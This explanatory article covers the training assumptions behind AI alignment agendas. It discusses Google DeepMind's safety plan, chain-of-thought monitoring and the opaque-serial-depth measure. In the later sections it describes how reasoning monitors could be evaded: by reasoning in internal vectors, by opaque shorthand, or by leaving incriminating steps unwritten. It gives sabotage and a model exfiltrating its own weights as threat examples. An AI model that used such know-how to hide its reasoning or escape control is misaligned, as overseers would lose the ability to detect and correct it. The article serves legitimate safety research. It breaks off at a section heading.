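# Assumptions about language-model training behind AI alignment research

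## How language models are trained and what alignment research assumes about it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers cannot experiment on a future system, so most study the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude and hope that what they learn will carry over. An alignment agenda is a line of research that states how it would help make advanced AI safe. Examples include reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and reverse-engineering a model's internals.

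Developers build today's leading models by one broad method, the language-model route. They pretrain a network on large amounts of mostly human-made data, then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using gradient descent throughout. AGI may or may not arrive by the same route. Alignment agendas rely on five assumptions about this route, each tied to a particular point in the making of a model: that models reason through readable text, inherit habits from human writing, store what they know in weights found by gradient descent, improve gradually from one generation to the next, and are the forerunners of AGI.

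### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Companies disclose little about how they develop their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The best-documented models are therefore open ones. For example, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with their data, code and training logs, and described each stage of their development in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

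Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network has one task: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log(probability given to the actual next token)

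With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Gradient descent is the method for bringing that number down. For every weight, it works out how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

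The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, which the team adjusted in this way over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. The network learns grammar and chemistry because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

The assumption of gradient-trained weights is that an AGI's knowledge and skills will sit in numerical parameters that gradient descent found and that normally stay fixed while the system is in use. Researchers who study what a model's weights do rely on this assumption, because otherwise they would be studying the wrong object. It would be false if an AGI drew most of its ability from a memory that it rewrites as it works, from hand-built symbolic components, or from a learning rule that keeps changing the weights during use. Current practice already departs from the assumption somewhat,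 since developers often fine-tune models further after release and connect them to outside databases of recent facts. But those updates arrive in batches, and most of the ability still comes from training.

Pretraining also gives a model its human-text prior, the habits, concepts and meanings it acquires by learning to predict human writing. A model trained on millions of apologies, contracts and arguments can use words like "honest" roughly as people do, before anyone has trained it to be honest. Alignment research that relies on this prior assumes that it will survive later training and still shape how an AGI behaves. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, argues that imitation of people is what lets developers get helpful and honest behaviour from today's models so easily, and that a future AI that learned its behaviour mainly by reinforcement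 would lack that advantage.

People write less of the training text than they once did. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, which other models wrote. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned software changes into tasks, ran AI agents on them and kept 1.1 million records of the agents' work, averaging about 91,000 tokens each. Including material from other sources, the developers had 134 billion tokens of such records for pretraining. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 also lists synthetic data, alongside public internet text and private datasets.

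*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, goes furthest. The team expanded about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic questions, reasoning and answers, then trained small models only on that text, without separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model with about 600 million weights came within 0.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 points on multiple choice, although it was trained on far fewer tokens.

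The Pleias models still inherit a prior from human text, but indirectly. The team started from articles that people wrote and expanded them using models trained on human text. The resulting models are also tiny by current standards. But the work shows that a usable language model does not require direct exposure to a broad sample of human writing. Researchers whose agenda relies on such exposure need to specify how much of it must remain, and whether text generated by models trained on human writing is an adequate substitute.

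### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the chain of thought

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, using the same next-token procedure as pretraining. Many developers add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

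In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own training material. The kind that matters most for reasoning uses tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in model development, describes a setup with two programs. A generator has the model write attempts, and a trainer uses them to update the model's weights. Suppose the model tries one problem eight times and succeeds twice, for an average score of 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each attempt's score, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the tasks also included acting in a software sandbox, using a search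 engine and dealing with a simulated user.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a second open project, reports that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. Building the base model took about 47 of those days, and fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning took the other nine. On that evidence, most of the machine time goes to learning the human-text prior. But a short stage can still change a great deal about what a model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation during use.

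That extra computation is mostly a chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning model wrote out the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans.

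Developers deliberately train models to write out their reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues added written reasoning to the data late in base training, fine-tuned the model on long synthetic examples of it, and then applied preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

There is also a structural reason for models to reason in writing. In a standard transformer, the design behind most leading models, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers, 61 of them in the K2-Horizon flagship. Later tokens can consult the internal numbers that earlier tokens left behind, but a result computed at layer 40 can feed only into layers above 40. A train of reasoning that stays inside those numbers runs out of layers. To continue, the model has to write a token and start again from the bottom with that token as input. (Researchers have a measure for how far computation can run without such a readable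 step, the opaque serial depth.)

Current language models have a text bottleneck, meaning that long reasoning must pass through written tokens that people can read. The assumption is that AGI will have this bottleneck too. A new design could remove it by feeding the model's internal activations directly back into its first layer, so that long reasoning no longer has to be written down. The assumption could also fail while the model still writes out its reasoning, if what the text means to a reader no longer matches how the model uses it. Training that scores only the final outcome could allow this, because it puts no direct pressure on the intermediate steps to be good English.

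The Pleias models show that written reasoning can still be hard to read. Their training traces use a shorthand chosen by the designers, with special symbols for inference, certainty and checking, which packs a reasoning step into one or two tokens. A person can follow it with the key but would struggle without it. The same project also shows why the definition includes the word "long". When the team retrained a model without the reasoning traces, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 41.8%, while accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Short problems may need no written steps, which would leave little text for a monitor to check.

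### From one model to the next, and on to AGI

The two remaining assumptions concern what happens after a model is finished.

Gains are gradual when capabilities improve slowly enough between model generations for researchers to check and update safety work in time. A fast-improving field can still meet this condition if safety work is fast enough to keep up. Safety results need re-checking because a new model may not be built from the previous one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one, so a safety result about its predecessor may not hold for Astra and has to be tested again.

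The safety report, which relies on evidence from before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a study takes fourteen months to go from first experiment to usable tool, models will by then be able to complete tasks about four times as complex as when it began. Some tools may still work on these models and others may not. The assumption fails if capabilities jump within a single research cycle, either because a new method appears or because models speed up the development of their successors. *No Second Run* describes a small feedback loop of this second kind, in which more capable models solve harder tasks and the records of their work become richer training data.

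The precursor assumption is that current models resemble AGI closely enough for findings about them to carry over. Thane Ruthenis disputes this in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Older theories of alignment predicted that a general intelligence would plot carefully and conceal its aims. Language models did not seem to do this, so many people concluded that the theories were wrong. Ruthenis concludes instead that language models lack something that general intelligence requires, and he asks why anyone should presume the field already has a complete theory of cognition.

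The argument is valid, but it depends on keeping high confidence in the older theories, and it weakens with every ability that language models gain. It also helps clarify what the precursor assumption claims. The assumption could be false even if language models reach AGI, because the systems that get there might behave unlike the ones in today's experiments. It could also hold for a new kind of AGI, if that AGI resembles language models in the one respect relevant to a particular study.

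### Why the assumptions often go unstated

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who came to the field from computational neuroscience, broadly divides alignment work, with many exceptions, into empirical studies of current systems and theory about idealised agents. He thinks empirical researchers implicitly assume that the AI that needs aligning will be like current AI, while theorists implicitly assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so only a fully general solution will work.

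In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that many researchers readily agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future of AI as though no such change were coming. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. That estimate is the impression of someone who disagrees with them and isn't based on a survey. Still, the pattern is plausible, and researchers could fall into it without acting in bad faith.

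Part of the explanation is that papers rely on the assumption only when they connect their results to AGI safety. Suppose a paper reports that a monitor caught nine in ten of a model's sabotage attempts. That finding is true or false regardless of how AGI arrives, but the assumption is needed to claim that the monitor will help make AGI safe. This claim often gets only a sentence in the introduction, and reviewers focus on the experiment because they can check it.

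In ordinary engineering, tests can expose a bad premise. If a bridge design rests on one, the test structure cracks and the engineers look for the reason. But an alignment method can pass every test on current models while relying on a false premise about AGI, because the system that would expose it does not exist yet. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, nobody will be able to revise the premise afterwards. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, write their premises down, which makes their plans much easier to examine.

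The assumptions lead to five questions about a research agenda, which come from several such disputes rather than a single founding text. They ask whether the agenda depends on models reasoning through readable text, on the prior models learn from human text, on weights trained by gradient descent, on capabilities improving gradually, and on today's models being precursors of AGI. Many agendas depend on some of these but not others, so the questions are kept separate.

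### Auditing an agenda

An auditor first writes out the steps by which the agenda's research is meant to lead to a safer AGI, specifying who does what and when. For example, the auditor might write, "Researchers will find the internal signature of deception, and developers will scan each new model for it before release and withhold any model that shows it." A claim like "Interpretability will help us understand models" is too vague to audit.

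The auditor then removes one assumption, changes nothing else, and follows the chain to see where it breaks, if it does. For example, a test that puts a system in a simulated office and records whether it leaks confidential files needs only the system's actions, so removing the text bottleneck doesn't affect the test. When the chain does break, it does so in one of three ways.

- The method may be impossible to run. A monitor that reads the chain of thought has no input if the system reasons entirely in internal vectors.
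- The method may run and give results that do not carry over. A questionnaire that reliably picks out flattering language models could be put to a very different AI, which would fill it in, and the score might predict nothing about how that AI behaves.
- The method may finish too late. If it takes a team eighteen months to map a model's internals and a dangerous successor appears after six, the map could be perfectly accurate and still not help.

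The questionnaire case deserves the most suspicion because its failure is the hardest to notice. Operators notice when a monitor has nothing to read, and a research programme's missed deadline is easy to see. But a questionnaire score that has lost its meaning looks the same as a valid one, so developers may keep relying on it.

A research agenda rarely loses all its value when an assumption fails, so it also helps to record which parts would remain useful. Testing software and well-designed, repeatable experiments may transfer to a new kind of system even when the old results do not. Well-aligned language models could also help people build and oversee a different kind of successor.

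Removing one assumption at a time is an imperfect test because some of the assumptions are not independent. An AGI that learned everything by trial and error in a simulated world would lack the human-text prior, and would probably lack readable reasoning too. Single removals show which part of an agenda depends on which assumption. Estimating how likely the whole agenda is to hold up requires combining the probabilities of its assumptions.

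### Putting numbers on the dependence

All the values and probabilities in the next two examples are invented. Suppose an agenda is worth 10 units if AGI comes by the language-model route and 3 units if it comes any other way. Its route dependence is the share of its value that would be lost on a different route:

route dependence = (10 − 3) / 10 = 0.7

Now give the language-model route a 60% chance. The expected value of the agenda is

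0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

A second agenda worth 6 units on every route has a route dependence of zero and an expected value of 6. The first agenda is more route-dependent but still has the higher expected value. The two are equal when the probability of the language-model route falls to 3/7, about 43%. High route dependence is therefore not an objection in itself, but it measures how much a funder's choice depends on a forecast.

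It is hard to forecast when the next AI paradigm will arrive. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many again. Under this rule, the chance that something of age T survives a further t years is T / (T + t). The essay counts nine years since the transformer, and 9 / (9 + 3) is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. The rule uses no information about AI except its age, and the estimate does not settle whether language models will reach AGI before the next paradigm arrives. But it is enough to show that someone who expects AGI soon cannot assume a new paradigm is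 decades away.

An agenda may also rely on several assumptions at once. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A programme that shaped a model's character through its pretraining data and then checked the result by reading the model's chain of thought would rely on two assumptions, the human-text prior and the text bottleneck.

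Suppose each of these two assumptions has a 70% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If they always both hold or both fail, it is 70%. In general, the chance that both hold is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given that the first holds. For example, if the text bottleneck were 90% likely to hold given that the human-text prior survives, the chance of both would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. An agenda worth 10 units when both assumptions hold and 3 otherwise has an expected value of 6.4 if they are independent and 7.9 if they always both hold or both fail.

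Which figure is more accurate depends on what would make the assumptions fail. A new paradigm could eliminate the human-text prior, the text bottleneck and the precursor assumption together, which pushes the estimate towards 70%. A language model redesigned to reason in internal vectors would lose the text bottleneck but keep its human-text prior, which is a reason to expect one to fail without the other.

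## Google DeepMind's safety plan and its stated assumptions

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. A long section sets out the plan's assumptions about how AGI will be built. The plan is for systems that would match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.

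Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the assumptions, explained them to Daniel Filan in episode 45 of the AXRP podcast. Many had been implicit in the team's research, and Albanie found it useful to ask what evidence supported them and when the team would have to abandon them. The main text lists five assumptions. The extended abstract lists only four, omitting the one that matters most for route dependence, which is that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm.

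### What counts as the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues define the paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Examples include language models and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combined reinforcement learning with search.

This definition is very wide. Albanie told Filan that replacing the transformer would not break the assumption. Evolutionary search, which varies a system and keeps the best versions instead of following a gradient, would plausibly fit too. Uploaded human brains would not fit, and neither would expert systems that acquire little of their ability by learning. When Filan suggested an agent that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, Albanie thought parts of the plan would need heavy revision, but conceded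 that some of the oversight research might still apply.

Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research. Albanie called the assumption that the current paradigm will continue one of the looser ones in the plan. It is loose enough that it could hold even if two assumptions behind much alignment research fail: that systems have a prior learned from human text, and that they reason in text. The paper's examples of progress within the paradigm include later Go programs that learned from self-play, without human games, and neither assumption is true of such a system.

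The evidence for continuation covers about five years, to 2030. Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, a year. If both trends continued, effective training computation would grow about elevenfold a year. Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or the minimum time per training step would stop the growth in computation. They judged that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

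Shah and colleagues also argue that a rival paradigm is unlikely to take over soon. They know of no competitive alternative, developers have already committed money and skilled staff to the current paradigm, and continued progress weakens the incentive to look elsewhere. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper approaches. Not knowing of a rival is also fairly weak evidence, because a new approach may look unpromising until shortly before it overtakes the old one.

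Filan offered a cruder estimate, that if the paradigm has survived twelve years, one might guess it has about a one in twelve chance of failing each year. At that rate, it has about a 65% chance, or (11/12)^5, of lasting another five years. Albanie's defence was that the team would very probably replan within that period anyway. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, likewise says the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, in remarks quoted in the forum post *rohin shah on agi safety*.

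Google DeepMind describes two ways the assumption could fail. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was meant to address. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate, and the laboratory will have to fundamentally rethink its approach. The plan does not specify what observation would lead it to do so.

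### Superhuman ability, uncertain timelines and acceleration

The plan assumes that AI capability will not stop at the human level. The best chess program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, while the human record was 2882. With that gap, the program should score about 98.8% against a player with the record rating. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems are becoming more general, and that they looked for a principled reason for progress to stop at the human level and found none. This is probably the easiest of the five assumptions to accept.

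Google DeepMind assumes only that the timing of powerful AI is uncertain, and finds it plausible that it will arrive by 2030. The forecasts it collects disagree widely and can shift quickly. In surveys, AI researchers estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate estimate was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

They also consider it plausible, though not certain, that AI systems will speed up AI research and so produce still better AI researchers. They use a simple growth model to show what this depends on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Then

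growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, progress accelerates, with each doubling of efficiency taking less time than the last. For example, if λ is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before at r = 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, and about 11% less time at r = 1.2.

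The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it does not rule out a value above 1. In the other areas, such as computer vision, the median estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model overstates growth by leaving out the computation that experiments need, and understates it by holding the stock of computers fixed. The plan requires only enough evidence to justify preparing for acceleration, and these results provide it.

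### Continuity in inputs, not in time

Approximate continuity is the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. If it holds, Google DeepMind can test its methods on each model and correct them before the next, without preparing now for arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues expect some surprises but assume they will not be too large, too frequent or too general.

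Google DeepMind's evidence is strongest for averages over many tasks. For example, Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of its training computation. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Google DeepMind found only a few cases in which performance jumped from chance to above 90%, and those involved roughly a tenfold or larger increase in training computation.

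Some apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. If a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, raising the accuracy on each token from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 11% to 60%. A smoother measure would make the change look less dramatic. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that users often care whether the whole answer works, and that researchers may identify the smoother measure only after the jump.

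The assumption does not limit how much progress can happen in a month. Filan asked how a plan based on repeated testing could work if progress were very fast, since people need time to run an experiment, interpret it and build a fix. Albanie replied that the laboratory would keep estimating how far ahead its safety measures would hold, and would reassess them more and more often. Filan imagined milestones arriving every three days and then every day and a half, and asked whether AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. Albanie agreed, and said that progress would have to stop if the laboratory could not become confident enough in using AI systems this way.

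This answer assumes that AI will speed up safety research about as much as capability research, which is not in the numbered list of assumptions. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors expect roughly equal acceleration at first but say the longer term is hard to predict. They also say the plan does not primarily aim to automate safety research. Albanie explained that the plan would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated sharply.

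Stopping would also require agreement from people outside the safety team. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in 2026, Shah described the team's role as advisory. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would prevail. (Shah was speaking personally, not for the company.)

### Why the plan favours methods that are ready soon

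Because AGI might come by 2030, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" plan, one whose measures a developer could put in place at short notice. They therefore favour methods that fit easily into the way developers already train and deploy models. These methods are more ad hoc and less polished than approaches that could give general theoretical guarantees, but those approaches might not be ready in time. They also work within the current paradigm because, they say, nobody can design effective safeguards without a basic picture of how AI will be built.

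This reasoning requires only a modest chance of short timelines, because a laboratory with no usable methods when AGI arrived could not wait for better ones. Short timelines also make the assumption that the current paradigm will continue more likely to hold, since a rival has less time to emerge. If AGI takes decades, the argument for the current paradigm, which covers only five years, will no longer apply, and research that takes longer to produce results will be worth more. The authors recommend investing in such research, including formal methods and agent foundations (the theoretical study of idealised agents), but leave it outside the plan.

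The timeline assumption thus affects the whole choice of methods, while the other assumptions support particular parts of the plan.

| Part of the plan | What it involves | Main assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | AI systems help people judge AI outputs, for example by having two copies of a model point out each other's flaws to a human judge | No human ceiling, because people will need help; current paradigm, because learning and search need a signal of what is good |
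| Robust training | Developers look for situations in which the model fails and train on them | Current paradigm, because a trained model may behave badly in situations its training did not cover |
| Monitoring | A cheap system checks outputs and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one | Current paradigm, because full oversight costs too much to apply everywhere; continuity, because developers need to build monitors before dangerous capabilities arrive |
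| Interpretability | Researchers study the computation inside a trained model | No human ceiling, because outputs alone will become harder for people to judge |
| Safety cases | Developers assemble a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe | No human ceiling, because developers will need assurance before delegating more work to AI; continuity, when evidence from one model supports claims about the next |

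Google DeepMind already relies on continuity in its capability testing. Shah told Wiblin that the laboratory sets its danger thresholds with a safety buffer. If a model tested a month ago was below the threshold, a new one is unlikely to have crossed the whole buffer, so the laboratory does not need to repeat every capability test before release. But Shah does not extend this argument to a model's willingness to do harm, which small changes in later training could alter considerably. A safety case that depends on good behaviour therefore requires each new model to be tested.

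### Putting the five questions to the plan

The plan's list of assumptions covers gradual gains most directly, but its assumption is weaker than the one in the audit question. If capabilities improve smoothly as inputs increase, safety work has time to keep up only if safety research also accelerates.

The plan makes a limited form of the precursor assumption, which is that if the paradigm continues, AGI will resemble current models at least in being a product of learning and search. That resemblance may be slight. Shah told Wiblin that successful alignment of current models is weak evidence about future ones, because current models do not yet make arguments that people struggle to follow or reason in ways people cannot understand. He expects researchers to make progress on the underlying difficulties, such as oversight, before those difficulties become dangerous. The plan therefore depends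 more on its methods carrying over to AGI than on today's reassuring results carrying over.

Shah and colleagues say in the paper's statement of scope, outside its numbered list of assumptions, that they focus on large general-purpose models that gain their capabilities through gradient descent. This is narrower than the paradigm Albanie described. They allow for further training after release, but do not expect an AI to edit its own weights in the foreseeable future. They also postpone work on goal drift, in which a model develops new concepts while reasoning and its goals change as a result. They do so because current models are poor at learning during use and current architectures limit sequential reasoning.

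Those limits may not last until AGI. According to the newsletter article *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, has said that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning and better memory. Such a breakthrough could fall within the current paradigm and still create the risk that the plan puts off addressing.

The plan's stated assumptions do not include the text bottleneck. The paper mentions readable reasoning as one of several "safer design patterns" that developers could adopt, though doing so would somewhat hinder other goals. Much of the plan would still work without readable reasoning, since monitors can also examine a system's actions and internal activations, but overseers would lose a useful source of evidence.

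The human-text prior is also missing from the plan's stated assumptions, although amplified oversight benefits from it. When two copies of a model criticise each other's answers, the human judge has to understand the criticism, which is easier if the model learned its language and concepts from human writing.

Shah stated both assumptions to Wiblin. The first is that transformers have to put some of their long reasoning into text, because they have little opaque serial depth. The second is that people can read this text, because pretraining leaves the models "born speaking English". Shah's median guess was that chain-of-thought monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years. The plan's horizon is five years, so monitoring could stop being useful at about the time the laboratory already expects to replan.

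### Changes since the plan appeared

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a revised list of assumptions. Its co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote the plan, still gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Financial Times report. He rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived.

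Some of the advice based on these assumptions has changed. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people in the field had favoured adding alignment research to pretraining data so that models could help with that research. The prevailing view has since reversed, because such texts may teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade the safeguards they describe. Both recommendations depend on the human-text prior, since each assumes that what a model reads in pretraining affects how it later behaves.

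The laboratory's researchers have also paid much more attention to the text bottleneck. Three months after the plan appeared, several of the researchers who wrote it co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called the ability to monitor written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. In September 2026 Shah and Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the plan, published an essay on reasoning transparency through the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view. 凤凰网 reported that they saw a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency, but thought that regulation could help and that developers could keep building more capable models if they designed for transparency from the start. On this view, AGI will have a text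 bottleneck only if developers choose to keep it.

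## Monitoring written reasoning and the need for a text bottleneck

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads what a reasoning model writes for itself and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review. Korbak and colleagues, who argued for this approach in July 2025, also want to use written reasoning to learn a model's goals and to notice when a safety test has gone wrong, for instance because the model recognised it as a test.

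A model can write something incriminating in its reasoning partly because training treats reasoning and answers differently. Developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking answer is weak evidence about the model's intentions. In reasoning training, they mostly score the final result and not the steps, so a plan to cheat can appear in the reasoning even if training would penalise the same words in the answer.

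Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect monitors to work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning (necessity), and models tend to write out their reasoning even when they do not need to (propensity). Necessity is the much stronger reason. If a model cannot plan the theft of its own weights without writing, a transcript with no sign of planning is some evidence that it made no such plan. The same transcript is weaker evidence if the model merely tends to write its plans down, because further training could change that tendency.

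### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

The argument from necessity depends on the structure of the transformer, in which results move up through the layers and across to later tokens but never back down. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it in again at the first layer. A token carries little information, at most 18 bits in Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

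Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If it doesn't use what it writes, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers, however long the prompt. If it does use the text, the chain can run to 60,000 layers, but it has to pass through a token at least once every 60 layers. The model can still do an enormous number of calculations in parallel within 60 layers, so the limit applies only to work in which each step needs the result of the one before, as is often the case in planning.

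From this, Korbak and colleagues derive the "externalized reasoning property", which is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes. A monitor may still miss misbehaviour, because the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. The property also helps only if the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this likely for sabotage and for a model copying itself out of its developer's control, since both take planning and concealment. But they leave the question open, and a model that people trust with high-stakes decisions could do serious harm with very little reasoning.

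### Measuring how much reasoning can go unread

The number of layers is a poor measure of how far a model can reason without writing, because designers can disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead use circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory.

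A circuit breaks a calculation into elementary operations, called gates, with wires between them and no loops. In this version, a gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. It corresponds to the time the calculation would take with unlimited processors working in parallel. The depth of a function f is then

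depth(f) = the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes f

The size limit requires the number of gates to be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. This rules out giant lookup tables, which could replace a long calculation with a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any allowed circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure the depth of the circuit given by the network's design.

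They illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Since a gate can add only two numbers at a time, adding four takes two rounds, one for the two pairs and one for their sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

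- Each unit in the first hidden layer has a single input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU: 1 + 1 = 2.
- The second hidden layer needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition: 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer had 1,000 units instead of four, addition would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would rise only to 25. Making a network wider therefore adds little depth, while each extra layer adds its full depth to the total.

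To get from depth to opaque serial depth, someone marks certain points in the computation as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch of computation between marked points. In an ordinary language model the tokens are the marked points, so the measure covers the work behind a single token, regardless of how many tokens the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 family, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

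| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The smallest model accepts up to 32,768 tokens, or 2¹⁵, so its depth is 4,370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. These figures are upper bounds on the length of a chain of unread steps. They do not show how much of that depth a model uses for anything like reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not propose a depth at which a model becomes unsafe.

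The measure is more informative for comparing designs. In the bounds below, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each internal vector, and O(...) omits constant factors.

| Design | Longest unread path | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | Up through the layers once | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next | Up through the layers and along the whole text | O((L + T) log D) |
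| Transformer with a continuous latent chain of thought, which feeds its final internal vector back into its first layer | Through the whole network at every reasoning step | O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)), where T_cot is the number of reasoning steps |
| Model with black-box memory, which stores unreadable vectors between queries | Through every earlier query that shaped the memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

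If L = 60, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072, then log D is 12 and log T is 17. Without constant factors, the expression for the transformer comes to 60 × 29 = 1,740. For the recurrent network it is about 1.6 million, and for a latent chain of thought with 10,000 steps it is 17.4 million. The exact values mean little without the constants, but including them is unlikely to eliminate a gap of three or four orders of magnitude.

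### Why the measure also needs a human-text prior

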